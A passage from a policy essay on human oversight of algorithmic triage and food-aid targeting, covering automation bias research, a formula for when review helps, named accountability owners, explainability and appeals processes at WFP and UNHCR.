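Suppose the hospital in the invented case asks one senior nurse to review the software's recommendations for 240 patients in a six-hour shift. The nurse would have 90 seconds for each patient, with no allowance for breaks or bursts of arrivals. At the three to five minutes per patient given in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, the 240 reviews would take 12 to 20 hours.

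The reviewer first has to notice that a case needs attention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this as a signal detection task, in which the reviewer searches for cues that something is wrong. The reviewer may miss those cues because the screen is badly designed, time is short or their attention is flagging. On a busy night, a level 3 patient with near-normal vital signs looks like the other level 3 patients.

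The reviewer also needs information that the software lacked. Someone who sees only the software's inputs can do little more than repeat its calculation. A nurse beside the woman could ask how her pain began, but a reviewer at a distant screen could not.

The reviewer has to form a judgment with the software's answer already in view, and have the authority to act on it. A hospital may formally grant that authority but require a form, a phone call or a supervisor's approval for each override. Even small obstacles can discourage corrections. In a randomized experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Longo warns that people who operate crisis technology may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical means to interrupt or dissent.

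Finally, a reviewer may accept a bad recommendation to avoid blame. A nurse can point to the software after wrongly accepting its recommendation, but not after wrongly overruling it. Albright found signs of this incentive among US bail judges, who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, apparently because they made a mistake less damaging to the judge. But a hospital may still treat a nurse who followed the software as a "moral crumple zone", blaming them for a failure they had little control over.

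*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a similar list of requirements for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. A reviewer needs all four, so an override button can't make up for having too little time to understand the case.

### When review improves a decision

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a household stays on a ration list. Whether review makes such decisions more accurate depends on three numbers:

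net gain = e × c − (1 − e) × w

Here e is the software's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, and the reviewer catches 40% of the errors and overturns 3% of the correct decisions, the result is

0.05 × 0.40 − 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0200 − 0.0285 = −0.0085

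Accuracy falls from 95% to 94.15%. Even a 3% rate of wrong overrides can do harm because there are 19 correct decisions for every error. The table shows the results over 240 cases when one factor changes at a time.

| Review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 4.8 | 6.8 | −2.0 |
| Reviewer catches 60% of errors | 7.2 | 6.8 | +0.4 |
| Reviewer wrongly overturns only 1% | 4.8 | 2.3 | +2.5 |
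| Software is wrong 10% of the time | 9.6 | 6.5 | +3.1 |
| Reviewer sees only 40 flagged cases, containing 8 of the 12 errors | 3.2 | 1.0 | +2.2 |

With the other two numbers unchanged, review corrects as many errors as it adds when the reviewer catches 57% of errors, wrongly overturns 2.1% of correct decisions, or works with software that is wrong 7% of the time. Good software is hard to supervise because it leaves the reviewer few errors to correct. If it were wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer who caught 40% of the errors would add more errors than they corrected if they wrongly overturned more than 0.4% of the correct decisions. This is not a reason to buy worse software, since more errors would remain after the review.

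In the last row, the reviewer also has nine minutes per case instead of 90 seconds, so they would probably catch a larger share of errors. The gain depends on flagging the right cases. The woman's risk was just below the cut-off and her medical history was blank. Either would be a sensible reason to flag her.

Some evaluators judge oversight by how often reviewers disagree with the software. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses that rate to decide whether oversight in US welfare systems is nominal. A reviewer who never disagrees is a warning sign, but the rate doesn't measure whether the disagreements are right. The reviewer in the example overturns 4.85% of decisions, which is close to the 5% a perfect reviewer would overturn.

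The formula also gives all errors equal weight, whereas the hospital's 4% cut-off implies that a missed emergency is 24 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital could therefore let nurses raise a patient's priority freely but require a second opinion before they lower it. Most wrong overrides would then be false alarms, and review could be worth having even if it reduced accuracy. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a ration list with a fixed number of places, where wrongly adding one family means removing another.

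### How often people accept wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias help show what share of errors a reviewer might catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians.

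About 70% of the physicians in the trial consulted the AI's advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Those offered flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered good advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians had more than eight times as long per case as the nurse with 90 seconds. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

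Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) included that comparison in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 US clinicians cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and asked which of three treatments each patient needed. The researchers concentrated on predictions likely to mislead, about nine in ten of which were wrong. Clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI but 50% when they saw these predictions. They therefore rejected roughly half of the wrong ones.

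Advice can also influence people who don't simply accept it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate at least two weeks later. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one. A time limit didn't make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

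Researchers often measure this kind of influence as the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. Suppose a nurse would have put the woman's risk at 4.6%, sees the software's 3% and settles on 3.8%. The weight is 0.5, and the woman's estimated risk is now below the 4% cut-off even though the nurse did not fully accept the recommendation. In a study of cancer risk that Rosbach and colleagues cite, general practitioners gave an AI's advice an average weight of 0.54.

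The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced a larger effect. The 27 radiologists believed they were using a new AI product. It was right about the first 10 images, which built their confidence, and wrong about 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 45.5% of the time, and inexperienced ones 19.8%. The 40% in the example above would therefore be a fairly good result.

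*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to try hard. The medical experiments above used professionals, so they can't be dismissed on those grounds. But most of them used written cases or images, so reviewers couldn't question a patient, who would have been their best source of extra information.

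### How well people choose what to overrule

A reviewer can also do harm by overruling software that is right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use more relevant private information and to overreact less to striking events.

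A reviewer who overturns decisions at random is worse than no reviewer. Overturning 3% of decisions this way corrects 3% of the errors but also reverses 3% of the correct decisions. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, accuracy falls by 2.7 percentage points.

Ambulance dispatchers in Copenhagen also had trouble telling good alerts from bad ones. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that monitored emergency calls for possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw the alert in a random half of the calls that triggered one. They recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests with a visible alert and 90.5% of those with a hidden one, a difference that chance could explain.

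If dispatchers had acted on every visible alert, they would have recognised 22 more cardiac arrests. But about 82% of the alerts were false, so their scepticism was understandable. If dispatchers had followed all the alerts across both halves of the trial, they would have caught 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances are free, and the service's managers should decide that rather than a dispatcher in the middle of a call.

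### Green's objection

Green concludes from earlier evidence of this kind that people can't reliably perform the oversight that policies require of them, and that these policies make faulty software look safe enough to use.

Green doesn't think that requiring "meaningful" oversight solves the problem. According to the documents that call for it, reviewers should be free to disagree, understand the software, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on the software's answer. Green replies that people who are free to disagree often do so badly, that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check. The job is also contradictory, since an agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions.

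The second flaw concerns accountability, because an agency can cite the software's precision to justify using it and then point to the human reviewer when someone objects. Green's example is the Austrian employment service, which described its algorithm as an objective and precise way to assess job seekers but told critics it was only a "second opinion".

The best evidence against Green's first claim comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial (N = 4,681) in a US county where teams of about five social workers had minutes to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

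The teams didn't simply follow the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that with the score, they didn't have to search through a family's history and could concentrate on the new allegation and what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score alone would have. This estimate is less certain because legal and practical obstacles kept the study from including a group in which the algorithm decided by itself.

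This trial shows that people can add a lot to an algorithm even when they have little time. But the reviewers worked in teams, discussed each case, and had information that the tool lacked. One nurse reviewing each case on a screen for 90 seconds would also satisfy a law that only requires a human in the loop.

### Four ways to improve review

Choosing more carefully which cases to leave to human judgment is the most obvious improvement, but it can lead to worse decisions. Jabbour and colleagues also tested a version of their software that hid predictions likely to be wrong and told clinicians that the model "defers to you". Accuracy recovered only from 50% to 55%. Clinicians failed to give 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% when they had no AI. Some may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand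 that it didn't mean this. The researchers also used known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and a hospital wouldn't have that information for a new patient.

Warnings about unreliable AI advice may help reviewers catch errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with errors planted in the advice on three. Half of the physicians also saw the program's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. But half of the advice was wrong, so there were far more errors to flag than there would be in a product fit for a hospital.

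Asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the score should reduce its influence, but the evidence that this improves decisions is mixed. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned 70 US physicians to see an AI's analysis either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, compared with 75% with conventional resources only. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps.

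The trial used no planted errors, so it provides little evidence about protection against bad advice. It also showed that the physician's diagnoses could influence the program's. In a sample of 58 cases, the program's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time otherwise. People who have already made up their minds may also ignore good advice, as the doctors in MARS-ED mostly did. The stronger reason to record a first judgment is that a hospital can then compare it with the final decision and see what the software changed.

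An institution could measure the numbers in the formula directly by giving reviewers test cases with known errors, as in the trials with planted errors. One reviewer's results would be imprecise. A nurse who caught 12 of 30 planted errors would have a rate of 40%, give or take about 18 percentage points, so pooled results for a department would be more useful. Test cases may also keep reviewers alert. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that experienced recruiters working with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better, and argues that the most accurate AI may not produce the best results when people and AI work together. A hospital should run such tests on past cases or in training, because an invented patient in a live queue could delay a real one.

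The last improvement is to protect people who overrule the AI. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, surveyed 162 triage nurses in nine Shanghai hospitals who had used an AI triage system for at least three months. Nurses who felt able to question or override it without being punished had more favourable attitudes towards using it. The survey didn't measure whether their overrides were right, and given the results of the bail study, many may not have been. A hospital that protects good-faith overrides should also tell nurses how those cases turned out, so that they can learn which of their reasons were good.

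These improvements answer part of Green's objection, but an agency still has to show that they work in its own setting. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, provide evidence that the planned human review works, and win approval after public scrutiny. Measured values for e, c and w would be good evidence to require.

### Matching the review to the decision

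*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who approve each decision (in the loop), people who monitor and step in (on the loop), and people who set goals and check overall performance (over the loop). It recommends combining these roles according to the stakes. The table divides the last group's work into sampling and auditing.

| Form of oversight | What it catches best | Triage within minutes | Monthly ration list |
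|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each case | Facts about one person that the software lacks | By the nurse who sees the patient | Only for flagged households |
| Monitoring with power to stop | Sudden faults | By the head of the shift | Before the list takes effect |
| Reviewing samples | The error rate and repeated mistakes | Afterwards, to correct the system | Before distribution, with household visits |
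| Auditing the rule | A bad target, weight or cut-off | Before launch and after each retraining | Before each new formula or cut-off |

For triage, the nurse at the desk should approve each case, because that nurse already spends a few minutes with the patient and can learn things that never reach the software. A second person who approves all 240 cases from a screen would add little. That person would do more good by checking flagged patients and watching for sudden changes, such as a jump in the number of people at level 5, but would need a way to tell a fault from an unusual night. Samples and audits come too late to help the patient who is waiting, but they can reveal that the software regularly misses torn aortas.

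A monthly ration list allows more time but involves far more cases. Reviewing 20,000 households at 90 seconds each would take 500 hours, so a country director who signs the list can't have judged each family. Staff could instead compare the new list with the old one and check every household that lost its food because a single entry changed. That check would probably have caught the mistake about the absent son.

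A random sample can help reviewers estimate the error rate and find common mistakes. If 5% of the 20,000 decisions are wrong, visits to 400 households would find about 20 of the 1,000 errors and put the error rate between roughly 3% and 7%. The visits would directly help few families, but they could show that clerks often count absent relatives as household members. The agency could then correct all such records before anyone went without food.

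Checking records and visiting a few families is not enough if the rule is bad. An official who reviewed Robodebt's calculations one by one could have found the arithmetic correct every time, because the fault was in averaging a year's income. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) calls it an "oversight fallacy" to review outputs when the important choices came earlier. Before the rule applied to anyone, an audit would test it on typical cases, such as a student who worked for half the year or a young doctor at Stanford.

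More than half of local emergency management agencies in the US have at most one full-time employee, according to *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026). For these agencies, sharing an audit with many others is more realistic than promising that someone will check every case.

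## Naming the responsible person, giving reasons and hearing appeals

An audit might show that a hospital's cut-off is too high, or that an aid agency's clerks keep counting absent sons. The finding helps patients and families only if someone has the authority to change the cut-off or correct the records, and must answer for failing to. Dennis Thompson proposed making particular people responsible for an organisation's design before anything goes wrong. Hospitals and aid agencies could apply his idea to a scoring system by naming three people.

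### Three owners

The rule owner answers for the formula or model and its cut-off. The run owner answers for each use of the system, such as a monthly ration list or a night shift in an emergency department. The case owner answers for what happens to one patient or family. The table shows who holds each role in the two invented cases.

| Owner | Signs | May change | Must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
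| Ration cut, rule: country director | The formula, the cut-off and the number of places held back for appeals | Any of these, for the next list | Why these traits count, and whom the cut-off is likely to miss |
| Ration cut, run: head of targeting | Each month's list and the date of the data behind it | Whether the list goes out or staff rerun it | Why this list differs from the last one |
| Ration cut, case: appeals officer | The result of each flagged case or appeal | The family's record and its place on the list | Which entries produced the family's score |
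| Triage tool, rule: medical director | The choice of software, what it predicts and the thresholds | The thresholds, or whether the hospital uses the software at all | Why a missed emergency counts as 24 times as bad as a false alarm |
| Triage tool, run: nurse in charge of the shift | That the approved version is working and receiving patients' records | Whether staff use the software that night or triage by hand | Any known fault and what staff did about it |
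| Triage tool, case: triage nurse | The patient's level | The level, with a second opinion before lowering it | Why this patient got this level |

Nobody should sign for something they can't change. A country director doesn't control how much donors give but chooses how to spend it, so the signed plan should state the budget, the number of households left out and the alternatives the director rejected. The supplier of the triage software isn't in the table because patients have no way to question it. The medical director is responsible for the software instead, and so needs a contract that requires the supplier to answer the hospital's questions.

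An appeals officer can't judge 20,000 families a month, so the head of targeting is responsible for each household's place on the list until somebody flags the household or it appeals. Because staff move on, the record should show who signed and when, and whoever takes over the post should also take over the duty to explain earlier decisions.

### How far WFP follows its own rule

WFP already requires something close to the rule owner's signature. A 2022 circular from its executive director requires country offices to document their targeting decisions and set up a formal structure for making them, according to WFP's one-page summary. Under WFP's 2025 guidance on prioritising aid, the country director also approves the plan.

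The best compliance figures just predate that guidance, so they don't show how many directors now sign such plans. In an internal count from May 2025, 23 of 30 country offices reported having written procedures for their activities, and 20 had a targeting strategy, according to WFP's evaluators. Offices also rated how well justified and documented their 2024 approach was: 27% chose "strong", 60% "adequate" and 13% "needs strengthening". Audits then under way in five high-risk countries pointed to gaps between the paperwork and what staff did.

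The documents usually describe the method well but leave out the reasons for choosing it. The evaluators consider this understandable, because the reasons can be politically sensitive. For example, some host governments resist any cut in the number of people who get food, and a director who wrote that down could lose access to the country. An office could put such reasons in a confidential annex for auditors and donors, who have the power to object, though families would still not see them.

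A signature also means little if the signatory's colleagues don't understand the rule. In several offices, the evaluators found that programme staff had a limited understanding of how analysts choose criteria and weights or calculate a proxy means test. In Haiti, analysts, managers and programme staff were slow to fix an odd requirement because they cooperated poorly. Partner charities had to register at least 125% of the planned number of households, and staff then had to remove the excess regardless of what the checks on those households showed. With 1,000 places and 1,250 registered households, staff would have to remove 250 even if all 1,250 qualified. If one named person had been responsible for the rule, that person would have had to defend the requirement or change it.

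WFP has made more progress on dividing up the work. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and South Sudan, it increasingly has one partner select households, another register them and a third hand out the food. This makes mistakes easier to trace and harder for one organisation to hide, but it costs more. WFP also recommends spot checks there, and a full rescoring if more than 10–20% of the sampled households were wrongly classified. That is a good rule for a run owner, who then knows in advance when to stop a list. The evaluators couldn't verify that staff had carried out the checks.

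### What a record must hold

Owners can explain a decision months later only if someone recorded it properly at the time. The table lists what an agency would need to reconstruct the family's removal in the ration case.

| Item | Entry for the family | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Four children, two working adults, iron roof, with the source and date of each | Was a fact wrong? |
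| Version | The formula in force that month | Had the rule changed? |
| Score | 32 | Was the calculation right? |
| Cut-off | 30 | Had the line moved? |
| Override | None | Did a person change the result, and why? |
| Time | When the list ran and when the text message went out | What could staff have known? |
| Person | The clerk, the analyst who ran the list and anyone who overrode it | Who can explain each step? |

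With this record, an investigator can remove the absent son, recalculate the score as 27 and see that the family lost its food because of the clerk's entry. Without the cut-off, the investigator couldn't tell a clerical mistake from a funding cut. Staff who correct the entry should also keep the old one, as in a hospital.

WFP's systems often separate these items. In the Congo, staff collect data on vulnerability in one system, then upload the list of recipients by hand to another, without the scores. A third system holds complaints and isn't properly linked to the register. A worker answering a family's complaint may therefore see that the family is off the list but not why. WFP plans to transfer lists automatically by December 2026 and to strengthen the link with complaints by June 2027, according to its *Management response to the recommendations from the summary report* (2026). For workers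 to explain exclusions, the transfers would need to include the scores and cut-offs.

A complete record is also more dangerous if it leaks, as the breach of WFP's data in Gaza showed. An agency can reduce the danger by letting only a few people see the full record and deleting the details once the time for appeals and audits has passed.

### Accountability for reasonableness

Even a perfect record can't show that the reason for a decision was a good one. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied this problem in health insurance, where someone has to decide which treatments to fund. They doubted that people would agree on a single principle for rationing, so they asked what process people could accept even when they disliked the result. Their answer, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions.

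- The organisation makes its decisions and its reasons public.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting needs with limited resources.
- People can appeal, and the organisation can revise its decisions when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Someone enforces the other three conditions.

The text message in the ration case fails the publicity condition because it gives a result without a reason. The formula probably passes the relevance condition, since a second wage helps a family buy food. The rule in Haiti would fail the relevance condition, because a household that passes every check learns only that the agency registered too many people. Ranking households by need or holding an open lottery for the last places would at least give that household a reason.

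The relevance condition excludes favouritism and bribery, but a hospital still has to choose between saving the most lives and helping the worst-off first, because fair-minded people accept both as reasons. Daniels and Sabin's process makes that choice more legitimate without showing that it is correct. It also doesn't require any particular person to answer for the choice, since an anonymous committee could publish its reasons and hear appeals. The conditions therefore work better when named people are also responsible for the decision.

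Enforcement is the hardest condition to meet in food aid. WFP's evaluators recommended that it require country offices to build enough flexibility into their lists for appeals to succeed. WFP only partially agreed, saying that a complaints channel can pass on an appeal but can't make a list flexible. That is true, but the flexibility depends on how WFP plans its lists. WFP also promised guidance on this and a template for handling appeals by June 2026. A requirement would do more than guidance because it would also apply to offices that don't want to hear appeals.

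### Whether fair rationing requires explainable software

If people deserve relevant reasons, software that nobody can explain seems unfit to ration anything. *“Just” accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about scarce medical resources. A hospital that gives an organ to one patient denies it to another, who may die. That patient deserves a justification showing that the decision rested on relevant facts. If nobody can tell how much each fact counted, nobody can give that justification or trace responsibility for a mistake.

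Their example is the allocation of livers. A newer British alternative to the simple MELD formula uses 28 variables, 7 about the donor and 21 about the recipient, but it still adds them up with known weights. Neural networks can detect more complicated patterns and predict more accurately how a patient will do with a particular liver, but they don't show how much each variable contributed. Even if a hospital leaves out a patient's address or occupation, the network may infer the same information from a combination of clinical variables.

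The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view, as Rueda and colleagues explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium with little idea of how the drugs worked, because experience showed that they were effective. London describes much medical decision-making as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque", and thinks it inconsistent to demand more of software. He thinks software should instead be tested carefully to prove that it is accurate. As an invented example, suppose that 80 of every 100 patients survive when a simple formula allocates donor livers, and 85 survive when a neural network does. Choosing the formula because it can be explained would mean five more deaths for every 100 patients.

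The comparison with lithium is weaker for rationing than for treatment. A doctor who prescribes lithium is trying to help the patient, whereas a patient who is refused a liver goes without so that someone else can be helped. Rueda and colleagues accept that opaque software is less troubling when everyone eventually gets the resource and the software only sets the order. But order can matter as much as refusal in an emergency department, where a patient with a torn aorta may not survive the wait.

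London's reply on bias is good because people can test software for bias without understanding how it works. If a neural network penalises people from poor districts, comparing its errors by district can reveal this even if the address isn't an input. An explanation can also miss a serious bias. It was easy to understand that the US software for finding patients with complex needs predicted costs, but it still underestimated how sick Black patients were.

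The public seems to lean towards London's view when lives are at stake. Rueda and colleagues cite experiments in which people valued both accuracy and explainability, but gave up some explainability for accuracy when the software allocated scarce treatments. Most members of citizens' juries also chose accuracy for kidney transplants, though they preferred explanations in criminal justice.

Agencies often don't have to choose between accuracy and an explainable method. In Bangladesh, the proxy means test, a weighted sum that anyone could check, found far more of the poorest households than the opaque phone model did. In Togo, the government had no recent survey on which to build such a test, and the phone model clearly beat a simple rule based on spending on calls. That gain is large enough to justify an opaque model in an emergency. But London's argument depends on such evidence, and WFP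 doesn't systematically measure whom its lists miss. An agency that hasn't tested its system can't cite accuracy as a reason to withhold an explanation.

### Explaining the rule and explaining one result

Whatever the law requires, an agency can usefully explain both its rule and individual results. It can tell everyone which traits count, where the cut-off lies and why, and it can tell a family what it recorded about them and how that affected their score.

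The family in the ration case would learn from the rule that working adults raise the score and that households scoring below 30 qualify, but they might still not guess what went wrong. An explanation of the result would read: "Your score is 32 because we recorded two working adults. With one, it would be 27, and you would qualify." The family could answer at once that the son left in spring.

If the formula ignored illness, explaining the result wouldn't help, because only the list of traits it used would show that nobody had asked about the mother's health. If a donor's funding cut had lowered the threshold instead, the family would need to know that nothing about them had changed. Otherwise they might spend weeks trying to correct a record that was already right.

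The case owner can usually explain the result, but questions about the formula or the budget have to go to the rule owner. People often take these questions to the local charity that hands out the food instead. WFP's evaluators found that these charities often hear complaints about targeting that they have no authority to resolve. People in the affected communities said they didn't know who made the decisions or how to contest them.

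### Appeals within minutes and within weeks

In a UK study, the promise of an appeal did little to make people more willing to let AI decide benefit claims, so the main reason to offer appeals is to correct mistakes. Appeals need to be faster when a mistake would do harm sooner.

A written appeal would be useless for the woman in the hospital case. She needs to be reassessed by a nurse with the authority to move her to level 2 immediately. Her vital signs are close to normal, so entering them again would produce level 3 again. The nurse therefore has to collect information that the software lacked, such as how the pain began and the blood pressure in each arm.

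Checking everyone this way takes a lot of staff time. If 20 people are waiting and each check takes three minutes, one round takes a nurse an hour, so repeating it every half hour would occupy two nurses. A department could start with the patients who say they feel worse and those whose estimated risk was just below the cut-off. A complaint to the medical director takes longer, but it can still change the thresholds for later patients.

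Ration lists allow more time for appeals, provided the agency hears them before it stops the food. UNHCR and WFP's *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes for Targeted Assistance* (2024) recommends this order and suggests that agencies consider delaying the cut for anyone still waiting for an answer. Ideally, families can appeal at any time, because an accident or a death can suddenly change their needs. Offices should also expect many appeals early on. In Rwanda in 2021, appeals peaked twice in the first two months and rose sharply after the first distributions under the new categories.

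These appeals mostly correct outdated or missing records. Families have a much harder time when the problem is the formula itself. UNHCR and WFP suggest that staff could reassess such families through a home visit, with different staff making the referral. But they advise against letting families request a visit, because too many would. Their joint targeting hub knew of no operation that had tried this as part of a joint appeals process. In Lebanon, the agencies were meant to use evidence from appeals to add new criteria, but had done so only to a limited extent.

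Lebanon also shows that agencies may suspend appeals when money runs out. In 2024, WFP cut the number of Lebanese households receiving food parcels from 39,000 in January to 30,000 by July. An appeals system had restored food parcels to 1,500 households by August, according to WFP (2025). The agencies suspended appeals for Syrian refugees from April to September 2025. Refugees could still complain and receive counselling, but the agencies would not reconsider their exclusion.

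There were no appeals in the June–August 2026 cycle either. WFP's *2026 Targeting Cycle* (2026) tells refugee families that the agencies chose recipients partly with a mathematical formula. The notice is unusually frank about why there were no appeals: the agencies spent all the available money on selecting as many families as possible from the start. But a family with a wrong entry in its file has to wait for a later reassessment.

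Keeping some places free for appeals needn't reduce the number of families who eventually get food. The invented district from earlier has 3,000 places for the 3,000 households most in need, and the formula misses 1,200 of those households. Suppose the agency holds back 240 places, and half of the 240 households that would otherwise have received them are among the neediest. At first, the agency leaves out 120 more of the neediest. If it then fills all 240 places through well-founded appeals from other households among the neediest, it reaches 120 more of them than it would have without a reserve.

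The gain from an appeal depends on how quickly it is decided. In a three-month cycle, a successful appeal that takes two months secures only one month of food. That is a good reason to avoid a slow process with home visits in a cycle as short as Lebanon's, but correcting a wrong entry could take minutes.

### The households that never appeal

Most of the 1,200 wrongly excluded households would get nothing from an appeals system, even a fairly good one. Suppose half of them know they can appeal, half of those file an appeal, and 80% of those succeed:

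1,200 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 240

The other 960 stay excluded. The table shows what happens when the system improves.

| Change | Households restored | Still excluded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 960 |
| Reviewers accept every valid appeal | 300 | 900 |
| Every household knows it can appeal | 480 | 720 |
| Every household knows and files | 960 | 240 |

Perfect reviewers would restore aid to only 60 more households, while telling everyone about the appeal would restore it to 240 more. The families who don't appeal are probably not a random selection. WFP's evaluators found that people often take complaints to local leaders, and that displaced people and minorities may lack access to those leaders or fear retaliation.

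A small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a list is accurate. In the Congo, complaints about wrongful exclusion fell from 21.8% of all feedback in 2023 to 7.7% in 2024. The evaluators attribute the drop to better targeting, which may explain it, but the share would also fall if people gave up on complaining. In Haiti, WFP asked people who already received food, and 23.5% reported that some vulnerable households were missing from the list.

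An audit can find families who never complain. In the example district, 7,000 households receive no food aid. If auditors visited a random 350 of them, they would find about 60 (17%) that the formula had wrongly excluded, which puts the district's total between roughly 900 and 1,500. If 20 of those 60 were excluded because a clerk counted an absent relative, the same mistake would have affected about 400 households across the district. At the rates above, appeals would restore only 80 of the 400, but searching the register for similar entries could also find families that had never complained.

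### Food while an appeal is pending

Giving families food until they get an answer would spare them the harm of waiting, but someone has to supply that food.

In the example, 300 wrongly excluded households file appeals. Suppose 600 of the 5,800 rightly excluded households also appeal. Feeding all 900 for a month would take 900 rations, nearly a third of the district's supply, and only one in three would go to a household among the neediest. If extra food were available, feeding them all would be worthwhile as long as a hungry family missing a ration was more than twice as bad as a less needy family receiving one. If the food came from families already on the list, feeding them all would do harm, because 60% of the families losing rations would be among the neediest.

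The agency would do better to promise continued food only to households that were already receiving it and lost it because a single entry changed. If 100 such households appealed and 70 were right, the promise would use 100 rations a month, and a larger share of those rations would reach the neediest than on the ordinary list. The family in the ration case would keep its food until someone checked whether the son was still there.

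Agencies don't always follow this order. In 2025, UNHCR began checking whether refugees were still in Lebanon. WFP (2025) reports that 42,000 households had their assistance suspended from June until they could be verified. By mid-September around 20,000 were back on the list, which is almost half if the figure refers to households. Some of the others may have left the country, and paying people who have left is a waste. But any family still in Lebanon lost up to three months of assistance while it waited.

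### Scapegoats, staff time and gaming

Named owners could easily become scapegoats. A ministry could cut the budget and leave the country director to take the blame, or a hospital could blame the triage nurse who signed the decision. The arrangement protects them only if the record shows what each could change and what they asked for. In WFP's staff survey, several people who worked on targeting said senior managers frequently contested their suggestions. If a head of targeting warns that a cut-off will miss many sick people and the director goes ahead, the record should include the warning.

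Publishing names can also put staff in danger. After refugees burned down the distribution centre in Kalobeyei, few staff would want their names on a public notice about ration cuts. An agency can publish the responsible person's job title and contact details for the role, and disclose the name only to auditors and investigators. A doctor at Stanford could reasonably expect to know who had approved the vaccine list, because those people faced no comparable threat.

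Appeals also take up staff time when agencies are cutting jobs. At half an hour each, 900 appeals would take 450 hours, or about 11 weeks for one full-time employee. Two-hour home visits for all of them would take 1,800 hours. An office can save much of this time by first correcting simple errors in the register and visiting only when staff can't settle a case from records. UNHCR and WFP also advise using existing hotlines and help desks to receive appeals. Auditing 350 households at two hours each would take another 700 hours, so an office with very few staff may have to do a smaller audit and accept a less precise result.

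A more serious objection to disclosure is that families can game the criteria. Once they know that a second working adult adds 5 points, some will say that a son has left when he hasn't. If only 5% of the 5,800 rightly excluded households got onto the list this way, they would take 290 places, more than the 240 that appeals restored. Some traits are easy to hide. In Haiti, owning a motorbike disqualifies a household, but a family can leave its motorbike with a relative on the day of the survey.

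Keeping the selection criteria secret doesn't stop people with connections, though. In Nigeria, people who weren't receiving food told the evaluators that local leaders influenced who was selected, and such leaders are likely to learn the criteria even if the agency doesn't publish them. UNHCR and WFP favour a short list of public criteria, partly because families who can check whether they qualify are less likely to file hopeless appeals. An agency can publish the criteria without the exact weights, and show each family the information recorded about it after the survey but before the cut takes effect. A family could still lie in its appeal, so the appeals officer would have to check the claim. If a mother says her son has left, the officer can ask the neighbours or visit the house.

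## What the law requires and who can be sued

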